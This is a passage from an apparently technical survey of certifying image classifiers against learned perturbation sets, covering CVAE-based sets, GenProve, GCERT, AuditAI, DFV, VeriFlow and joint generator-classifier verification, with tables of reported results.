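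The MNIST experiment serves as a check on the method because the change has a known formula. Each digit was rotated by up to 45 degrees, scaled by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, and placed at random in a larger frame. The method needed little data here. A CVAE trained on only one changed version of each digit reached an approximation error of 0.10, about the same as one trained on a fresh version every time. The method did worse on a norm ball of radius 0.3, with errors of 0.25 and 0.27 for two architectures. Random noise has no structure that a latent code could summarize. The exact set is already available for a norm ball, so it doesn't need to be learned.

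For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter used a public collection of corrupted images at its highest severity. They included four kinds of blur, three kinds of weather (snow, frost and fog) and five digital effects, such as low contrast and JPEG compression. This gave 600,000 training pairs, and training took 22 hours on one graphics card. The 0.005 error comes from using the encoder's code for each test image. A gradient search starting from that code should have lowered the error but ended at 0.006, so the set may contain better matches.

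The CIFAR-10 experiment is only partly a test of real-world change, because software produced all twelve corruptions. The snow, for example, is an image effect added to a photograph. The lighting experiment used real photographs that other researchers had taken of a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. None of the 25 is the "clean" one, so Wong and Kolter trained on random pairs of photographs of the same scene. On 30 scenes that were not in the CVAE's training data, the approximation error was 0.006. It rose only to 0.009 when they adapted the model to images with 16 times as many pixels.

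Using a clean image in each training pair helps when one exists. On CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter also trained a CVAE on pairs in which both images were corrupted. Its reconstruction error was about 50% higher than with clean and corrupted pairs, and its KL divergence was more than twice as large, because it had to learn to turn snow into blur as well as to add each of them.

### Choosing the latent radius

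The latent radius involves the same trade-off as the radius of a norm ball. Wong and Kolter prefer to err on the large side, because a set that is too small understates the threat. Their rule uses the encoder once more, on held-out pairs. For each pair, they measure how far the encoder's mean lies from the prior network's, in units of the prior network's deviation, and take the largest value:

δ = max ‖(μ(x, x̃) − μ(x)) / σ(x)‖

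The resulting ball contains the encoder's mean code for every held-out pair. On CIFAR-10 this gave δ = 28.

The maximum distance depends on the most extreme pair, and most pairs lie much closer to the centre. Wong and Kolter therefore report robustness at smaller radii, taken from percentiles of the same distances. On CIFAR-10, a quarter of the encoded corruptions lie within 2.7, half within 3.9 and three quarters within 10.2. For lighting, half lie within 7.35 and three quarters within 8.81, and the maximum is 17.

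The distances depend strongly on the type of corruption, so δ = 3.9 does not cover the milder half of each type. A radius of 5 includes all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but leaves out snow, frost, fog, glass blur and elastic distortion. A result at 2.7 or 3.9 therefore applies to certain blurs and digital effects but not to winter weather, even though the CVAE's training data included both.

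### Training classifiers against the learned set

Methods designed for norm balls work on the learned set with little modification. Wong and Kolter used randomized smoothing to obtain statistical certificates, and adversarial training to improve robustness without proving it. Adversarial training repeatedly uses a gradient search over codes to find an image in S(x) on which the classifier does badly, then adjusts the classifier to do better on that image.

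They tested each CIFAR-10 classifier with a stronger search of 50 steps. The last three columns show the percentage of test images that the classifier still labelled correctly after the search. The search can miss changes that cause errors, so these percentages are not certified and the true worst-case accuracy may be lower.

| Training method | Clean images | Corrupted images | Unseen corruptions | Attack, δ = 2.7 | Attack, δ = 3.9 | Attack, δ = 10.2 |
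|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 20.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Maximum-norm robust | 89.7 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 60.2 | 50.7 | 23.6 |
| On corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| On random CVAE outputs | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Adversarial, on the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

At radius 3.9, adversarial training reached 66.1%, compared with 37.2% for training directly on the corrupted images. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 17.8%, but that is the result for standard training.) Training on random CVAE outputs alone reached 63.3%, so most of the improvement came from the generator rather than the adversarial search. The search helped more at radius 10.2, where it added 12 points.

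The last two methods have a built-in advantage in the attack columns, because the same CVAE produced both their training images and the attacks. The columns for ordinary corrupted images are a more independent test. The gain over training on corrupted images is smaller there, with 90.3% against 87.7% on the twelve known corruptions and 89.9% against 85.0% on three that were absent from training. One of those three, Gaussian blur, closely resembles the defocus blur in the training data, so this is modest evidence of robustness to new kinds of change.

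The classifier trained against maximum-norm noise withstood the attacks better than the one trained on corrupted images (50.7% versus 37.2% at radius 3.9), although it was much less accurate on ordinary corrupted images. High accuracy on typical corruptions is evidently a poor predictor of worst-case accuracy.

The generator helped less with lighting. The task was to label each pixel of a photograph with its material, such as wood or fabric. Training on the real photographs under all lightings gave 45.2% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, compared with 41.7% for adversarial training. Adversarial training did better under attack at the full radius of 17, with 35.4% accuracy compared with 27.1%. Some attacks at that radius cast dark shadows over the objects, and it is unreasonable to require the correct label when a shadow hides the material completely.

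### Learning from unpaired images

Pairs are hard to collect outdoors. To photograph a street in sunshine and in snow, someone has to return to the same spot months later, and by then the parked cars have moved. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) instead uses two separate collections, such as traffic signs in clear weather and different signs in snow. The images don't need to be paired or labeled.

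Without a paired snowy image x̃ to reconstruct, the objective compares whole collections of images. Training chooses the generator G that minimizes a distance between the distribution of the snowy images and that of the outputs G(x, z), where x is a random clear image and z is a random code. Robey and colleagues call the trained generator a model of natural variation.

A generator can match the distribution of changed images without preserving the content of each image. For example, one that turned every clear stop sign into a snowy speed-limit sign, and vice versa, could match the snowy collection perfectly if both signs were equally common. Training the generator to reconstruct the changed image in each pair would penalize this mistake directly. Robey and colleagues instead rely on the generator's design to prevent it. They use MUNIT, an existing system for translating between image collections,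 which represents an image's content separately from its conditions. The generator keeps the content of the clear image and varies the conditions.

Robey and colleagues also don't fit a radius to data. In every experiment, each number of the code ranges from −1 to 1, with two numbers for small images and eight for larger ones. A code this short suits verification, but its limits were not measured against the range of real snow. The approximation error isn't available either, because computing it requires the real changed version of a given image. Instead, they saved the generator at several stages of training and used each version to train a classifier. The earliest version produced noise and gave almost no benefit, and accuracy rose as the generator improved. They acknowledge that a learned model isn't guaranteed to reflect natural conditions accurately.

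In tests by Robey and colleagues, the method generalized to more severe conditions. Snow in CURE-TSR, a dataset of traffic signs, ranges from level 0 (none) to level 5 (a blizzard). They trained a generator on levels 0 and 2, and a classifier with labels from level 0 only. At level 5 the classifier was 70.7% accurate, compared with 60.9% for one trained in the ordinary way that also had labelled images from level 2. For haze the difference was larger, 70.1% against 47.5%. A generator can also transfer between datasets. One that learned low brightness from a different set of traffic signs raised accuracy on CURE-TSR from 47.6% to 73.0%. These results measure accuracy on test images, and a generator that helps in training could still omit changes that a certificate should cover.

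Wong and Kolter argue that pairs let a model learn more targeted and complex changes than translation between datasets does. Robey and colleagues reply that their method handles harder, natural shifts, while Wong and Kolter's CVAE learned simple corruptions. Both have a point. Most of the CVAE results concern software effects, but its lighting pairs are real photographs, and some of the unpaired experiments also use artificial weather. For certification, the stronger argument for pairs is that they let researchers measure what the learned set misses.

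Montasser (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, analyses learners that train for robustness by interacting with an attacker, without learning a perturbation set, but a verifier then has no explicit set to search.

Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), includes both the unpaired method and the verification project with Wu and colleagues. The team chose the CVAE set for verification and cited Wong and Kolter's theorems as evidence that it captures real shifts.

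## Other generative models that define the inputs to be checked

The CVAE's perturbation set is a ball of latent codes around one clean image. Researchers have also verified lines, boxes and other regions of latent space, using several kinds of generator. The choice of region and generator changes what a certificate guarantees.

Some generators, like the CVAE, describe how a particular image can change. The original image has a known label, so the classifier can be required to give every changed version the same label. GenProve, GCERT and a method that attaches an encoder to the classifier work this way.

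Other generators, such as those in DFV and VeriFlow, model the whole distribution of inputs. Each latent code then produces a complete image instead of altering an existing one, so there is no original label for the network to preserve. The requirement therefore has to compare the network's outputs with one another, or the generator has to be trained on images of a single class.

### GenProve: the line between two codes

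Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, verify a straight line in latent space. They first called their verifier ApproxLine and later GenProve. One of their tasks starts with a photograph of a face and its mirror image. An autoencoder, which is an encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce images, turns the two pictures into codes e₁ and e₂. The set to check contains the decoder's output for every code

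e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁),  0 ≤ α ≤ 1

As α increases, the head in the decoded image turns from one side to the other. The autoencoder is trained on single photographs, so it needs no paired images, but each query needs two images as endpoints.

Verifiers based on linear bounds fail here, as they do on wide rotations, because they would also have to certify a blurred average of the two end images. GenProve follows the line itself. Multiplying by a matrix keeps a segment straight, and a ReLU bends it only where some neuron's input crosses zero. If the verifier cuts the segment at those points, each piece stays straight, and the resulting chain of segments matches the network's output exactly.

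The number of segments grows from layer to layer, especially in a decoder, so GenProve replaces runs of short segments with boxes. In an example by Mirman and colleagues, a chain runs through the points (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2). Its four segments represent 20%, 20%, 20% and 40% of the original line. A ReLU turns the negative first coordinates into zero, which splits two of the segments in half and makes six in total. The first five lie close together, so GenProve puts them in one box, with the first coordinate between 0 and 1 and the second between 2 and 4.5. The box represents 60% of the original line and the remaining segment 40%.

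The program then passes the box through the last layer using interval arithmetic and computes the segment's output exactly. Every point in the box gets the correct label, but part of the segment does not. At least 60% of the line is therefore classified correctly, and cutting the segment where the label changes gives the exact percentage.

GenProve can prove that the label holds along the whole line, or give lower and upper limits on the share of the line where it holds. These limits are certain, unlike an estimate from samples, but they assume that α is chosen uniformly, which is not based on how often people turn their heads by a given angle.

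The main tests used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes such as "bald" and "young". The decoder had 74,128 neurons and the attribute detector had 24,676. For 100 pairs of photographs with matching attributes, GenProve's upper and lower limits were less than 0.002 apart on average, and it took under 30 seconds per pair. A verifier using a standard convex abstraction was the fastest method but proved nothing. Exact tracking often ran out of memory, and sampling often reached the 60-second time limit before narrowing the range as far as GenProve did.

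In a test on one face and its mirror image, GenProve proved that at least 32 of the 40 attributes kept their value along the whole line between them. In another test, Mirman and colleagues moved a face's code in the direction that adds a moustache. They proved that 30 attributes never changed, and that the detector's answer for "no beard" held on at least 83.522% and at most 83.528% of the line.

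A failed query doesn't show which network is at fault. If the detector's "young" label changes halfway through a head turn, the detector may have made a mistake, or the decoder may have drawn an older face. Mirman and colleagues treat the result as a measure of how well the two networks agree, unless the user has reason to trust one of them.

Yuan and colleagues add three objections to using lines between pairs of images. First, the second image may not exist. Certifying a network on images of a dog standing up, for example, requires a picture of the same dog standing. Second, images along the line may change in other ways, such as in the person's gender as the head turns. Third, the changes along the line may not stay between those of the two end images. The line from a digit to a copy rotated by 30 degrees could pass through one rotated by 90 degrees.

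### GCERT: one direction for each change

GCERT, which Yuan and colleagues built to meet these objections, also verifies a line in latent space. The line starts at the image's own code z and extends a chosen distance in a direction that represents one kind of change, so GCERT does not need a second image. The method relies on two properties of the generator, which they call independence and continuity.

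Independence means that moving in one direction changes only one feature, such as the mouth and not the hair. To find such directions, GCERT computes the generator's Jacobian J at the code z, a matrix of how much each pixel changes when each number in z changes slightly. It splits JᵀJ into a simple part and a noise part, then uses singular value decomposition to extract perpendicular directions from the simple part. For one set of high-resolution faces, all but about 35 directions left the picture almost unchanged.

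GCERT also uses the directions with no visible effect. To open just the eyes, it takes a direction that changes them and keeps only the component that leaves the rest of the face unchanged.

Continuity means that the picture changes gradually along the line. To encourage this, Yuan and colleagues retrain the generator with an extra penalty. At each training step, they pick two random codes and a third code between them, and penalize the generator for any difference between the third code's picture and the corresponding blend of the other two pictures. A generator that satisfied this penalty perfectly would fade one picture into the other instead of rotating it, so the ordinary training objective, which rewards realistic images, has to counteract the penalty.

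Restricting the inputs to a line makes complete verification feasible. A line entering a layer of N ReLUs crosses each neuron's zero point at most once, so the layer splits it into at most N + 1 pieces, whereas a high-dimensional region can contain up to 2ᴺ combinations of active and inactive neurons. For 20 ReLUs, that is 21 pieces compared with about a million combinations. Later layers can split each piece again, and Yuan and colleagues give the complexity for L layers as (N²)ᴸ instead of (2ᴺ)ᴸ, which is polynomial in the network's width but still exponential in its depth.

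Exact tracking also requires a piecewise-linear generator. Image generators usually keep pixel values in range with a final sigmoid or tanh, which is not piecewise-linear, so GCERT replaces it with two ReLUs that clip the values to between 0 and 1.

Yuan and colleagues compared GCERT with DeepG, which bounds rotations and shifts from their formulas. On 100 MNIST digits, GCERT's average gap between the lower and upper bound on a pixel was about 40% narrower than DeepG's, at 0.075 against 0.120 for rotations up to 30 degrees and 0.087 against 0.144 for shifts up to 4 pixels. In their introduction, they give the improvement as around 60%, which is roughly how much wider DeepG's gaps are. GCERT took about 0.2 seconds per image and DeepG more than 2, but GCERT ran on a graphics card and DeepG on ordinary processors.

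The comparison also favors GCERT because the two methods bound different sets of images. DeepG's bounds are wide partly because they must contain every true rotation. GCERT's bounds only have to contain the images its generator can produce, so they would be narrower if the generator left out some rotations.

For complete verification, Yuan and colleagues used four MNIST classifiers and measured how far they could change each of 100 digits before the label changed:

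| Classifier | Rotation | Shift | Scaling | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 fully connected layers | 41.1° | 6.5 pixels | 32% | 0.98 s |
| 3 layers, 2 of them convolutional | 52.9° | 7.6 pixels | 39% | 1.76 s |
| 6 layers, 4 of them convolutional | 72.3° | 9.1 pixels | 44% | 3.86 s |
| The same 6 layers, trained on transformed digits | 90.0° | 9.3 pixels | 51% | 3.85 s |

On larger images, they gave up completeness. For face recognition, they used GenProve to bound the share of each line on which the network's answer about whether two photographs showed the same person stayed the same. This share was between 97.6% and 100% for head turns, but only between 60.3% and 69.7% for changes to the eyes, such as closing them or adding glasses.

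The weather experiment comes closest to the distribution shifts that the CVAE was meant for. Yuan and colleagues trained a CycleGAN, a generator that translates between two collections of unpaired images, such as sunny and rainy roads. It learns to keep the content because translating a picture to rain and back has to reproduce the original. A single number between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the weather. With an incomplete verifier, they tried to prove that a driving network would keep its steering decision on 500 road images:

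| Weather | Strength 0.2 | Strength 0.5 | Strength 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 97.5% | 80.3% | 70.9% |
| Fog | 96.2% | 75.2% | 61.7% |

The strengths have no physical unit, so a fog strength of 0.8 doesn't correspond to a known visibility in metres.

GCERT's guarantee is exact for the generator's line, but Yuan and colleagues go further and argue that the line contains all the intended changes and nothing else. Their argument rests on a condition that limits how much the generator may stretch or shrink distances:

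d(z, z′)/C ≤ D(G(z), G(z′)) ≤ C·d(z, z′)

Here d is the distance between codes, D is the difference in meaning between pictures, and C is a constant. D has no formula, so nobody can compute whether the condition holds. Even if the condition holds, it doesn't guarantee that the generator produces the right pictures. A generator that rotated every digit smoothly but drew it slightly too thin could satisfy the condition without producing any of the real rotated digits.

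The better evidence is a test of codes sampled along lines for rotation, shift, scaling and shearing. In 10,000 checks for each type and range of change, every picture stayed within the range set by the end images. However, the test measured only a rectangle drawn around the digit. No similar measurement exists for rain or facial expressions.

GCERT also has a narrower scope than certification over a ball of codes. Each line covers one change, so separate certificates for rain and fog don't cover rain and fog together. The Jacobian describes only small movements around the starting code, so a direction that changes only the mouth near that code may affect other features farther along the line.

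### Verifying from the features instead of the image

GenProve and GCERT both pass their lines through an image decoder, which is often larger than the classifier. The decoder expands a short code into thousands of pixels, and the classifier condenses the pixels into a few features. A verifier could avoid both steps if the code and the classifier's features were directly connected.

*Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) connects the classifier and the generator through a shared encoder. In its system, AuditAI, the encoder turns an image into a code, from which one branch predicts the label and another reconstructs the image. The verifier takes a range of values for one number in the code, such as the one that controls the angle of a face, and passes that range through only the label branch. Training rewards accurate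 labels, good images and tight bounds at the same time.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, AuditAI certified changes 25% larger than those certified for a model trained against pixel noise, at the same verified accuracy of 88%. The size of a change is the Euclidean distance between the images. The gains were 22% on chest X-rays, 19% on pictures of towers and 24% on faces.

AuditAI also gives users a range for each type of change, so they can encode a new image and check whether it falls inside the range. The proofs cover changes to the training images, and the range is an average over those images plus or minus a standard deviation. A new image inside the range therefore doesn't have a proof of its own.

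Hanspal and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2023, attach the generative model to the classifier's own layers. They split the classifier into early layers φ, which extract features, and a task head t, which turns the features into a label. An invertible encoding head h then converts the features into a code of the same length:

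z = h(φ(x)),  so that  t(φ(x)) = t(h⁻¹(z))

The right-hand side no longer contains the image. The verifier starts with a set of codes, runs h backwards to obtain features, and passes them through the task head. A decoder helps train the encoding head and later turns counterexamples into images, but the verifier never has to process the decoder.

The equation makes the guarantee stronger in one respect. If the verifier certifies a set of codes, the classifier gives the certified label to every image whose code lies in the set, including real photographs that the decoder would reproduce badly. With GenProve or GCERT, the guarantee covers only images the decoder can generate, so if the decoder cannot generate glasses, the verifier never checks a face with glasses.

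Hanspal and Lomuscio define three kinds of region: a line between two images, a range along a number trained to represent one labelled attribute, and a maximum-norm ball around a code. They tested lines between faces and their mirror images on a network that classifies gender. For comparison, they ran the same verifier on the same 100 queries with a decoder placed in front of the classifier:

| What the verifier had to process | Activations | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided | Seconds per proof |
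|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder, then classifier | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 |
| Deeper decoder, then classifier | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 |
| ResNet-18 decoder, then classifier | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 | – |
| Encoding head with 32 numbers, then task head | 64 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Encoding head with 392 numbers, then task head | 1,300 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 |

The time difference is convincing, and so is the failure of the largest decoder, which produced the best images of the three. Hanspal and Lomuscio also cite a result in which GenProve proved the label along the whole line for only 23.8% of queries on a network with 64,000 activations. The proof counts in the table are harder to compare because each row describes a different set of images. Some of the 39 counterexamples for the small decoder may come from its poor image quality. On the other hand, when the encoding head is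 near the end of the network, the verifier checks very few of the classifier's layers.

The method also worked on deeper networks. With ResNet-18 classifiers, Hanspal and Lomuscio proved 96 of 100 queries about traffic signs that were rotated, resized or seen in perspective, and 94 of 100 about three-dimensional objects seen from different positions.

Certification rarely succeeded on full balls of codes. With codes of 32 numbers, the largest radius certified was 0.01, and that worked for fewer than 10% of queries. Many of the successes above depend on the set being one-dimensional.

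Because the classifier helps define its own test, its early layers could give a turned head a code far from the line between the codes of the two end images. The certificate for the line would still be valid, but it wouldn't cover that head, which the classifier might misclassify. Hanspal and Lomuscio therefore measured how far the codes of real intermediate poses lay from the line. The distances were small for most queries and much smaller than with an untrained encoder.

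Counterexamples need an extra check because the decoder isn't an exact inverse of the encoder. On CelebA, only 34% of the codes that broke the requirement produced a picture that the full network also got wrong. A gradient search starting from those codes raised the figure to 100%. It took a median of 2.75 steps, compared with 174 for a search from scratch.

The encoding head can't be attached to just any layer, because late layers may no longer contain the information needed to describe pose or hair, and early layers have many features and so require long codes. Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge that the original classifier may have to be trained together with the generative model, so the method can't be used on some networks that are already trained.

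### DFV: a model of all the inputs

*Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, 2021) addresses requirements that apply to every input, not just to variations of one image. For example, whenever a clothing classifier labels an image a sneaker, it must rank "sandal" above "shirt". A verifier that searches all possible pixel values will almost certainly find a violation, but the image it finds will look like static.

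The DFV method places a generator M in front of the network N and checks N(M(z)) for every code z in a box. M can be the decoder of a variational autoencoder or the generator of a GAN. A GAN's generator is trained to produce images that a second network, which separates real images from generated ones, misclassifies as real. Both kinds of model learn from ordinary unlabelled images.

The box allows each number of the code to range from −c to c. The codes follow a standard normal distribution, so c counts standard deviations. Toledo and colleagues state that c = 5 covers 99.99994% of the distribution, but that figure is for a single number. They derive the box from a Euclidean ball of radius c. For a code of 100 numbers, a ball of radius 5 would contain almost none of the distribution, because a typical code lies about 10 from the centre. The box would still contain over 99.99% of the distribution.

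At c = 3, the value in their first experiment, the box holds 99.5% of the distribution when the code has two numbers but only 25% when it has 512. With 512 numbers, the corners of the box are 68 from the centre, while a typical code is about 23 from it. A verifier has to certify the corners too, even though the generator was trained on almost no codes near them.

The first experiment used 20 requirements for a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST. Toledo and colleagues had to keep the generator tiny so that all three of their verifiers could process it, so they used a two-dimensional latent code and a decoder with one hidden layer of 24 neurons. Even so, the counterexamples began to look like boots, trousers and sandals. The median similarity between the counterexamples and a larger autoencoder's reconstructions of them rose from under 0.1 to above 0.6.

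One verifier, nnenum, also proved requirements that no verifier had proved without the generator. It succeeded in 25 of 100 runs, with five runs per requirement. These proofs cover only the images that the 24-neuron generator can produce from two numbers, a small part of the variety in real clothing.

The second experiment used DroNet, a network with over 475,000 neurons that steers a drone from camera images. The requirements limit how sharply the drone may turn when the risk of collision is low. None of the verifiers could handle a network of this size together with a generator, so Toledo and colleagues used only an attack program. It found violations of all 10 requirements without a generator, of six with an autoencoder, and of two with a GAN.

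Toledo and colleagues note that GANs tend to draw sharper images than autoencoders but leave out more of the real variety. The GAN's lower count, two rather than six, could mean that it excluded unrealistic images or that it failed to draw the road scenes on which DroNet goes wrong. We can't tell which from the count alone, and a proof over the GAN's images would have the same ambiguity.

### VeriFlow: a radius that stands for a share of the data

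A box in an autoencoder's latent space has another weakness. The codes near the centre are the most probable codes, but they don't necessarily produce the most probable images. VeriFlow, the flow model introduced earlier, corrects this. A flow F is invertible, so each image x has exactly one code F⁻¹(x), and a formula gives the probability density of the image:

p(x) = p₀(F⁻¹(x)) · |det J(x)|

Here p₀ is the density of the codes, and J(x) is now the Jacobian of F⁻¹. Its determinant measures how much F⁻¹ expands or shrinks a small volume around x.

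Suppose code A has density 0.4 and code B has density 0.2. If the flow stretches space fourfold around A and leaves it unchanged around B, A's image has density 0.1 and B's image has density 0.2, so the less probable code produces the more probable image. If the flow stretches space twofold everywhere, the images have densities 0.2 and 0.1, in the same order as the codes.

VeriFlow is built so that the determinant is the same number K for every image. An image then has a density above t exactly when its code has a density above t/K. The flow therefore maps the most probable codes onto the most probable images.

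The remaining step is to choose a distribution of codes whose density depends only on their norm and falls as the norm grows. The most probable share q of the codes then forms a ball around zero with radius r(q), and the images made from that ball are exactly the most probable share q of the modelled data. For a Laplace distribution, which uses the sum of absolute values as its norm, the radius for a 95% share is 3 when the code is a single number and about 830 when it has 784 numbers. This ball has flat sides, so a verifier can describe it with linear constraints.

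A simple kind of layer keeps the determinant constant. It divides its input into two parts, u and v, and outputs

(u, v + m(u))

where m is an ordinary ReLU network. The inverse subtracts m(u) again. If u = 3, v = 5 and m(3) = 2, the output is (3, 7), and subtracting 2 from 7 recovers the 5. The layer shifts v by an amount that depends on u but never stretches anything, so volumes stay the same. VeriFlow combines such layers with invertible matrix multiplications, whose determinants are constant too. The whole flow consists of linear pieces, as a complete verifier requires.

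Abu Zaid and colleagues cite work showing that flows with a constant determinant can represent every distribution only if they also learn the distribution of the codes' norms, so VeriFlow learns this too. VeriFlow's code is much longer than DFV's, with 784 numbers for an MNIST digit compared with DFV's two for a clothing image of the same size.

In an early version of the work, Abu Zaid and colleagues trained a separate flow for each digit on images reduced to 10 × 10 pixels. They used a verifier to look for an image that a classifier labels as 7 or 8 with low confidence. Without the flow, the verifier returned visual noise. When they restricted the search to the most typical 1% of modelled images, it returned recognizable 7s and 8s. They also searched the atypical end of the distribution for images that the classifier labels with too much confidence.

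The version presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026 tests whether the flow fits the data. For digit 0, the norms of real images' codes closely matched the learned distribution, and the two cumulative curves differed by at most 0.0375. A ball for a share q should therefore contain about that share of real zeros. But the codes weren't spread evenly in all directions, and only about half of the 784 dimensions passed a test of whether positive and negative values were equally common. Abu Zaid and colleagues conclude that the ball probably contains the right real images along with some that don't resemble the data. These extra images would make proofs harder to obtain but wouldn't invalidate the ones that succeed.

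If the norms match less well, a user can adjust the radius until the ball contains the desired share of a held-out set. The share then applies to that set and to any future data that resembles it.

The verification experiment checks whether, for every zero modelled by the flow, the classifier gives the same answer on that image and on every image within a distance ε of it. This is a stronger requirement than labelling each modelled zero correctly. With ε = 0.001, the verifier Marabou proved the property in 3.7 seconds. Checking images individually took longer in total than this single proof once there were more than about 170 images with Marabou, or 160 with α,β-CROWN.

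These results fall well short of the theory. Marabou behaved erratically on the combined networks, so Abu Zaid and colleagues replaced the ball with a small box that held less than 1% of it. So the proof doesn't cover the most probable share q for any useful q. The value of ε is also tiny, about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. In the earlier experiments, Marabou's running time rose steeply as the set grew. It reached the 200-second limit on a set that an abstraction-based verifier certified in 20 milliseconds.

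### Why diffusion models are harder

None of these designs uses a diffusion model, although diffusion models produce far more realistic images than the small generators in these experiments. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in many steps. Each step runs a large network on the output of the previous one, so a verifier has to treat 50 steps as a single network 50 times as deep.

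Bounds get looser with depth. If each step made the range of possible values 20% too wide and the excess compounded, 50 steps would make it about 9,000 times too wide. Tracking a line exactly is also difficult, because every step can split the line into more pieces. The ResNet-18 decoder in Hanspal and Lomuscio's comparison, with about 200,000 activations, was already too much for their verifier to prove anything, even though it ran only once.

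Many diffusion models also add fresh noise at each step. For a CIFAR-10 image, 50 steps would add more than 150,000 random numbers, and the verifier would have to treat them all as inputs. Versions without the added noise avoid this, but their latent code still has as many dimensions as the image. The networks also tend to use smooth activations and multiply internal values together, so they aren't piecewise linear.

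One way around this is to train a small one-step generator to imitate the diffusion model and verify that generator instead. The certificate would then cover only the images the generator can produce, so someone would have to measure which of the diffusion model's images it misses.

### The designs compared

The table includes the CVAE set for comparison. The first four rows describe changes to one image, and the last two describe the whole distribution.

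| Design | Latent region | Paired training data | Meaning of the radius | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVAE set | Ball around the prior network's mean | Yes | Standard deviations, fitted to held-out pairs | Depends on the verification method |
| GenProve | Line between two codes | No, but each query may need two images | None; the two codes set the extent | Proof for the whole line, or certain limits on the share that keeps its label |
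| GCERT | Line from one code in a chosen direction | No | Strength of one change, with a unit only for geometric changes | Proof or counterexample for the generator's line if the generator is piecewise linear; otherwise incomplete |
| Encoding head | Line, range of one attribute, or small ball | No, but attribute ranges need labels | Distance in a code based on the classifier's own features | Proof for every image whose code lies in the region |
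| DFV | Box around zero | No | Standard deviations for each number of the code | Proof for every image the generator draws from the box; only counterexamples for the large network |
| VeriFlow | Ball around zero | No | Share q of the modelled data | Proof for the most probable share q in theory; for a small box within it so far |

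## Verifying the generator and the classifier as one network

GenProve and GCERT certify codes along a line, and their exact methods need a generator made of linear pieces. Wu and colleagues' method, presented at the security conference SaTML in 2023, has neither restriction. It checks a CVAE's perturbation set in all directions of the latent space at once. It also allows the curved activation function that most image generators use to produce their pixels, and most of the method is devoted to handling that function.

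### From images to codes

The requirement is that every image in the perturbation set gets the correct label:

x′ ∈ S(x)  ⇒  C(x′) = y

No simple formula tells a verifier which images belong to S(x). But S(x) contains exactly the images that the generator makes from codes within the latent radius, so the requirement is equivalent to

‖z‖ ≤ δ  ⇒  C(G(x, z)) = y

Wu and colleagues feed the generator's output into the classifier and treat the two as a single network, which takes a code z and outputs the classifier's scores for the image G(x, z). Combining them this way involves no approximation.

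The clean image x is fixed during a query, which simplifies the network further. The MNIST decoder reads 792 numbers: the 784 pixels of the clean digit and 8 numbers of code. Suppose its first layer has weights A for the pixels, weights B for the code and a constant vector b. Before the activation, the layer computes

Ax + B(μ + σz) + b = (Bσ)z + (Ax + Bμ + b)

Only the first term on the right depends on z. The rest is constant, so the prior network, which supplies μ and σ, runs only once, before verification starts. The joined network therefore has 8 inputs, compared with 784 for an MNIST classifier or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 one.

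The joined network has so few inputs that splitting their ranges is practical. Marabou, the verifier that Wu and colleagues used, has a mode that divides a query into parts and solves them in parallel. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that this mode splits input ranges by default only when the network has at most ten inputs. The joined network is within that limit, unlike an image classifier on its own.

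The method accepts only linear conditions on the code. The Euclidean ball that Wong and Kolter used is curved, so the verifier needs a flat-sided set, such as the box in which each number of the code lies between −δ and δ. The box contains the ball, so a proof for the box also covers the ball. But proving the property for the box is a stronger requirement, because the corners of an eight-dimensional box are about 2.8δ from the centre.

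### One sigmoid for each pixel

The smallest MNIST classifier in the experiments has 64 ReLUs. Joining it to the smaller of two generators adds 200 ReLUs and 784 sigmoids, one for each pixel. On CIFAR-10 the generator adds 4,096 ReLUs and 3,072 sigmoids.

The sigmoids are there because pixel values have to lie between 0 and 1. The function is

ρ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The sigmoid ρ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Its slope at t is ρ(t)(1 − ρ(t)), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at t = 0. The curve is convex (it gets steeper) to the left of 0 and concave (it flattens out) to the right, so its inflection point is at 0. Wu and colleagues call a function S-shaped if it is bounded and smooth, never decreases, and has exactly one inflection point. Tanh is another example.

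GCERT's clipping ReLUs avoid the curve but change the generator, whereas Wu and colleagues wanted a method for generators as people normally build them.

### Why one pair of lines stalls

A tiny joined network shows the difficulty. Its code is a single number z between −1 and 1. The generator computes v = 2z and draws two pixels with the same brightness:

w₁ = ρ(v),  w₂ = ρ(v)

The classifier's margin is w₁ − w₂ + 0.1. Since the pixels w₁ and w₂ are always equal, the margin is always 0.1 and the label never changes.

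To prove this, a verifier first needs an abstraction of the sigmoid. DeepPoly, the linear-bound method that Wu and colleagues start from, draws one line below the curve and one above it. Here v lies between −2 and 2, where the sigmoid goes from 0.119 to 0.881 and has a slope of about 0.105 at both ends. The lines run through the two end points with that slope:

0.119 + 0.105(v + 2)  ≤  w  ≤  0.881 + 0.105(v − 2)

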